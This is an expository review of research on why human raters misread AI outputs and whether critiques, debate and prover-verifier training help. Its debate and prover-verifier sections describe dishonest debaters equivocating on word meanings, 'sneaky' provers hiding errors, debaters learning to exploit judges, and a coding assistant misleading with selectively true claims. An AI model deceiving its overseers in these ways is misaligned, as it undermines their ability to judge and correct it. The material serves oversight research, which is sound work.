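Schmidtová and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of people who passed the checks with that of people who failed, so their study can't show whether the checks identified better readers. They also used an earlier set of judgements, in which 30 people had assessed each highlight and completed one check. About two-thirds passed, but even they often disagreed about whether a highlight contained invented information.

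A rater who passes such an attention check can notice a glaring mismatch, but might still overlook a missing "may" or an ambiguous pronoun. In the experiments Hosking's team ran on confident language, raters nearly always noticed when a response belonged to a different request, but overlooked most of the errors in ordinary responses. Attention checks are worth using because they can remove people who aren't reading, but attentive raters will still misread some responses. The checks may also miss raters who hand the work to a chatbot, since two of the language models in the hotel study passed the check.

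Time filters can catch raters who skip text, but they have a similar limit, because a rater can spend five minutes on a sentence and still misunderstand it. The privacy interface warned raters who tried to save an item in under 90 seconds, and the researchers removed clearly rushed work. At 240 words a minute, a rater can read 360 words in 90 seconds, so a rater who answers a much longer item in less time has probably skipped something.

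De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast answers as possibly low in quality. In their own data, however, raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, which gives little support for using speed to find disputed labels. The researchers also discarded trials in which people uncovered less than a tenth of the text, but these were only 1.9% of the total.

Filtering can also throw away useful labels. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out low-confidence labels and raters who often disagreed with the researchers. Neither made the reward model more accurate, and filtering generally made it worse. However, they measured accuracy against other labels from the same project, so they would not have detected any misreading common to the raters. If most raters misread a sentence, a filter based on agreement with other raters will remove the labels of the few who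 understood it.

### Better agreement or better judgements?

The table compares the evidence for each change.

| Change | Form of misreading it targets | Evidence on agreement | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive interpretations | Ambiguous wording and invited inferences | High in a project that also changed much else | Researchers' impression that they expose ambiguity |
| Comprehension questions | Skipping, or a chosen sentence | None | None |
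| Marking wrong words | Vague or unsupported objections | Poor | More than half of the checked marks were wrong |
| Written reasons and descriptions | Misreadings that a rater puts into words | No clear link for reasons from a menu | Annotations improved models' judgements; effect on raters unknown |
| Comparison after a first judgement | Skipping | Final labels only | Final labels only |
| Hindsight | Any misreading that leads to a bad decision | None | Better purchases by real people, mostly for other reasons |
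| Attention checks and time filters | Skipping by careless raters | People who passed still often disagreed | No comparison of those who passed and failed |

Hindsight has the strongest evidence of a practical benefit, because people using an assistant trained with it made better purchases than people using one trained without it, but its connection to misreading is weak. Naive interpretations address misreading most directly, but the evidence that they work is mostly testimony from researchers who used them. They still seem the best option for a developer to try first on summaries or answers about a document, because the reason to expect a benefit is clear and they require no new technology.

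Agreement between raters would be a poor way to judge whether these changes work, because it can fall as labels become more accurate. Suppose every rater reads the post first, misses the ambiguity in the summary of the dented car, and prefers that summary to a clear but slightly duller one. Now suppose they write naive interpretations before reading the post, and 30% notice the ambiguity and switch to the clear summary. The share of correct labels rises from 0% to 30%, while the chance that two raters agree falls from 100% to 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%.

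A fair test would randomly assign raters to write their interpretations of the summaries before or after reading the source. Other people would read only the summaries and answer questions about what happened, such as who dented the car. The better procedure would be the one in which raters more often chose the summary that these readers understood correctly.

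## Do critiques, debate and clearer writing by models help people read correctly?

A rater who has missed something in a response may notice it if a second model points it out. Suppose Ana sees this comment beside the longer lease answer:

> This could mean that a tenant who finds a replacement can leave without notice. The lease always requires notice.

Ana would probably look at the sentence again and see Ben's reading. But the comment might instead be, "The answer wrongly lets some tenants leave without notice." If she trusts this comment, she swaps her reading for Ben's and never learns that the sentence can be read both ways. A comment is also more text to read, and people can skip it, misunderstand it or believe it when it is wrong.

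Whether comments reduce misreading overall depends on how common it was to begin with. Let m be the share of readers who misread a passage, c the share of those whom the comment sets right, and f the share of correct readers whom it misleads. The share who misread the passage after seeing the comment is then

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f

Suppose a comment corrects half of the readers who misread a passage and misleads 5% of those who read it correctly. If 70% of readers misread the passage at first, the comment reduces that to 36.5%. If 10% misread it at first, the comment reduces that only to 9.5%. Help of the same quality is therefore very useful on a passage that misleads most people but makes little difference on an ordinary one.

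### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary. Raters listed all the flaws they could find in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. For each summary, one rater worked without the model's critiques and another saw up to eight of them, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

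Writers planted a flaw in some summaries. In one story, soldiers come to take away Yafa's father, but in the misleading summary they come for her mother. The table gives the results for these summaries. The writers of these summaries decided which of the listed flaws were valid. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | Alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
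| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid flaws listed per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Raters with help listed more flaws in total, and the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%, although the share that were valid hardly changed. The additional invalid flaws matter if they affect a score. Raters with help found flaws in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for raters without help, and gave an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Invalid or trivial complaints may explain part of that difference in scores.

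It is also unclear how many of the missed flaws involved misreading the summary. The researchers told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed. A rater who missed the change from father to mother had probably understood the summary but not read the relevant part of the passage.

A few of the published critiques concern how a sentence reads. One summary of a news article mentions a convention centre being turned into a field hospital, and then mentions a navy hospital ship. It adds that the city "was using it to move people away from coronavirus hotspots". According to one critique, the article doesn't describe the ship as having this purpose. Most readers would take "it" to mean the ship, so the critique exposed a sentence that was easy to misread.

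Critiques can also misreport the text. In one, the model suggested changing "tone dead" to "tone-deaf" in a summary that already had "tone deaf". A rater can dismiss that at a glance, but would need longer to check a critique that misreported the summary's argument.

Before asking people to list flaws, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped them choose between two responses. They used the combined verdict of five unaided people as the gold label. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model improved accuracy only slightly, which could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The experiment also could not have shown whether critiques corrected a misreading that most of the five shared, because a rater who overcame that misreading would have been marked wrong.

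The researchers also tried highlighting the quotations behind each critique, to point raters to the text without adding more claims about it. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting any phrases that appeared in both the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a stronger critic, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded thorough. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings, then used it to train CriticGPT.

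CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than did human reviewers from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete, edit or add comments, wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided people. So they removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms but let others through.

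McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the unaided reviewers did worse than the model. In order of importance, the reviewers made fewer comments, they didn't know some of the programming libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. Only the first could be mostly due to careless reading. In the paper's example, a function is supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checks whether the file's path starts with that name, so files in "/safedir-old" would pass too. A reviewer can understand exactly what the check does and still not think of this. In that case, the critique corrects an oversight in reasoning rather than a misreading.

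The researchers also tested CriticGPT on answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received similarly low ratings.

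That is weaker evidence of better reading than it seems, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic selected. If the critic selected a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, and that quarter contained every answer an unaided reviewer would mark down, then unaided reviewers would also have marked down 24% of the selected answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false critique. The result does show that a critic can direct a second reader to the labels most worth checking.

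More thorough critiques also raised more false alarms. CriticGPT was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims, but longer critiques contained more imaginary bugs. The researchers made this trade adjustable by generating 28 critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, since finding out would mean running the whole of RLHF once for each setting. They also warn that critics may introduce consistent biases. Raters who might otherwise make different errors will make the same one if they all see the same critique and misunderstand it in the same way.

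Both critics are much weaker than current models, which probably find more flaws and invent fewer. The findings about people are likely to hold for longer. People adopt many suggestions with little editing (raters in the summary experiment changed only 15% of the critiques they used), so a developer who shows critiques to raters should also measure how often they accept false ones. This would be easy with the interface that revealed a model's comparison only after raters had committed to an answer.

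### Debaters who change what a word means

In a debate, unlike with a critique, an opponent can object to a false or misleading claim. The judge still has to read the objection properly, and inattention contributed to at least a quarter of the wrong verdicts in the two sets of debates described earlier. A dishonest debater can also exploit how the judge reads.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this when people debated physics problems in arguments of at most 250 characters. They illustrate it with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater who has to defend the answer "five" might argue:

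- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater says that "between" includes both ends, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater says that 5 belongs only to the first group. Each defence works alone, but no single meaning of "between" supports the whole argument. A judge who accepts both has read "between" in two ways without noticing.

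Here the opponent could ask which meaning was intended. Exposing the ambiguity was harder in the physics debates. In one, a debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, "the iceberg sinks lower in the water and its displacement increases", so that water spills out of the tub. The remaining ice does sink lower and displace more water. But the tub would overflow only if the whole iceberg, including the air, displaced more, and it does not. Explaining this switch in meaning took more words than the honest debater had room for, and judges found it hard to follow. Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters also used ambiguous phrases when space was short.

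The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. In the prime example, it answers that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the second claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If several copies answer differently, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge.

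The questioning takes place out of the judge's sight, so it adds to the judge's reading only when a debater quotes from it. A language model debater is easy to copy. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues approximated copying by going back to the earlier round, fixing the debater's answer and replaying the debate from there. They found the method promising in several worked examples, but these examples do not measure how much it improves judges' accuracy.

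Cross-examination shows what a sentence's author will commit to, but not how other people will read it. If copies of the chatbot in the lease example were given the lease, they might all answer that notice is always necessary, but Ben could still read the sentence differently. The answer helps a reader only if it appears beside the sentence or replaces it.

A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true, as the coding assistant did by mentioning only the log-in tests. An opponent who must pick one claim to attack then has no false claim to attack. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together. The honest debater can choose that question and argue that passing the log-in tests doesn't show that the payment code works.

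### Arguments too large to check

The same update describes a problem that cross-examination does not solve. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that neither side knows where the mistake is. In the simplest example, both debaters know that a huge number has prime factors, but neither knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that no prime factor is below some value X and that none is above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which one to attack.

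Debates are harder to judge when the arguments are long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and two of them are wrong. Checking 50 steps at random has only about a 10% chance of finding either mistake. The honest debater can object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. Barnes and Christiano were able to construct long, flawed arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying.

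This also limits the mathematical case for debate. In theory, cross-examination greatly enlarges the class of problems that a judge with limited time can settle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Better reading would not help much here, because a judge may understand every step correctly and still be unable to tell whether one of the hundreds that nobody checked is false.

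### Debate with 507 human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test, with 507 participants across its experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate or talked to a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate and played the consultant. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

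| What participants went through | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with votes combined by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first and last improvements were statistically significant. The researchers calculated the group decisions in the last row from answers people gave individually after reading a debate. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, since 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

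The debate result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks from the headline figures. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because fewer than half were right at the start, some of the rise could have come from people becoming unsure and guessing. If all 92 had guessed, their final accuracy would have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six. Final accuracy was also 9 points higher for debate than for consultancy, but with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be between −6 and 24 points. Combining votes looks more useful, as it did in the earlier debates about science fiction stories.

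The length limit on the debates affects what the study can reveal about misreading. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which the researchers chose to keep people's attention. A debate was therefore no more than about 600 words and took two or three minutes to read, so participants had less reason to skip the end than a rater with two long responses. But short turns leave little room to clear up an ambiguity, which was the difficulty in the physics debates.

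The other feature is a rule that debaters had to keep to one general position throughout. One debater might have to argue that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that it concerned only exploratory research, because such aircraft had never existed. Without the rule, Carro and colleagues expected the models to exploit loose wording and drift towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge no real disagreement to settle. The rule makes the experiment cleaner, but it removes some of the ambiguity that judges would face elsewhere. Training also did not reward these debaters for winning, so they had no opportunity to learn which phrases people misread.

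The study also measured what participants believed, not whether they understood the debate. A participant who switched to the true statement may have learned a new fact from the debate, and one who didn't switch may have understood both sides and found the wrong one more convincing. Asking participants what each debater had claimed would have distinguished these people from those who misread the debate.

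Language models gained little as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less room to improve. Gemma's drop is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace human judges with a cheap model, because it suggests that a good debater can talk such a judge out of correct answers.

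### Why the results on debate differ

Earlier experiments on debate had conflicting results, most likely because the judges had different things to read. Debate clearly beat consultancy in the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams, where the debaters had a story that the judge couldn't see, so debate supplied missing evidence. Carro and colleagues report that short debates without full access to the text had not helped people on the same reading questions. They also cite work by Kenton and others in which debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when judges had the same information as the debaters. A 2026 study by Elasky and others found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

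A judge who misreads a text already has the information, so an opposing debater can help by getting them to reread it. None of these experiments directly tested whether debate corrects misreading in this way. A suitable test would show people an ambiguous or easily skipped passage, have two models argue about what it says, and ask comprehension questions before and after the debate.

Training debaters to win also risks teaching them to exploit the judge. According to the same literature review, Voudouris and others argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might limit the damage. Wells and others found that training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. However, a 2026 study by Kenton and others found that debate training led to less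 reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on a model's feedback.

Larger juries help only if their members make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as judges, expanding the panel from three to seven did not reliably improve its decisions. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, but made panels of seven copies slightly worse. Human jurors vary more than copies do, but if nearly all of them read "may meet your requirement" as a promise, an opposing debater who points to the word "may" will help more than another juror.

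### Writing that a weaker model can check

Critiques and debate add text around the original response but leave it unchanged. Developers can also train a model to write responses that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school maths problems.

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct final answers. The model got better at solving the problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, with each problem solved in several ways at once. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

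This is some of the clearest evidence that the way a model writes can cause wrong judgements. The checkers needed only school arithmetic and had the problem and solution in front of them, so lack of knowledge or evidence explains few of the errors. Many checkers probably ran out of time before they had followed the whole solution, which is closer to skipping than to misunderstanding a sentence. The reward came from an automatic check of the answer, so the model could not earn more by misleading a human reader. Its writing became harder to read because nothing in the training rewarded clarity.

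To prevent this, the researchers used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. Training went through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do.
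3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so that old tricks stop working.

The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. A solution fits its role if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

| | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average (V′ above 0) | +V′ | −V′ |
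| Average or less convincing | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns −1, less than the −0.5 for a wrong one with V′ = 0.5. This puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct, which seems odd, but an alternative that put correctness first worked less well, apparently because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

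The sneaky solutions show how errors can become harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, a mistake that anyone who knows the times table can catch. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, so the reader has to return to the question to see that "five times" applies only to the father.

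### What people gained, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are easy for the verifier to check are also easy for people. They had 75 people judge solutions, half of which were correct. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left nearly 16,000 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as those from the model before this training.

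The method therefore prevented the loss of clarity that came with rewarding correctness alone, but did not make solutions easier to judge than they had been at the start. OpenAI also reports that the prover's performance improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

Evidence on the sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. People got worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for the verifier's approval, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. That training did not significantly change how accurately people judged the prover's solutions.

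A small model is also an imperfect substitute for a human reader. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and when the two models were the same size, its solutions were strong but hard for people to follow. Unlike a human reader, a verifier also doesn't get bored by long solutions. The original solution to the problem about Shawna's father took two short sentences, while the version after five rounds restated every step, including Aliya's age. The added detail helps a reader who checks each line, but it also gives a hurried reader more text to skip.

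What the verifier sees could also matter for ambiguous wording. A verifier that has the lease might, like Ana, read the ambiguous sentence correctly and miss its other meaning. Training would then reward that sentence. A verifier that sees only the question and the answer, and has to state what the tenant may do, would be a better substitute for Ana's tenant. The developer could compare the verifier's statement with the lease, as raters did with their naive interpretations. This is untested, and it would need questions with known answers, as the maths experiment did.

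Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in whatever way works best, and a second could rewrite the solution for the reader. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, develops this idea by first training a solver for correctness alone, then training a separate "translator" to turn the solver's work into a form that a weaker system can check. Training the translator doesn't change the solver, so it cannot reduce the solver's ability to find solutions, although the translator may still make mistakes.

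A clearer rewrite of a model's explanation is a good basis for judging whether an answer is right, because a valid argument supports the answer no matter how the model found it. But an overseer who wants to know why the model did something shouldn't rely on the rewrite, because they might mistake it for the model's actual reasoning, which people are already bad at inferring from the original text.
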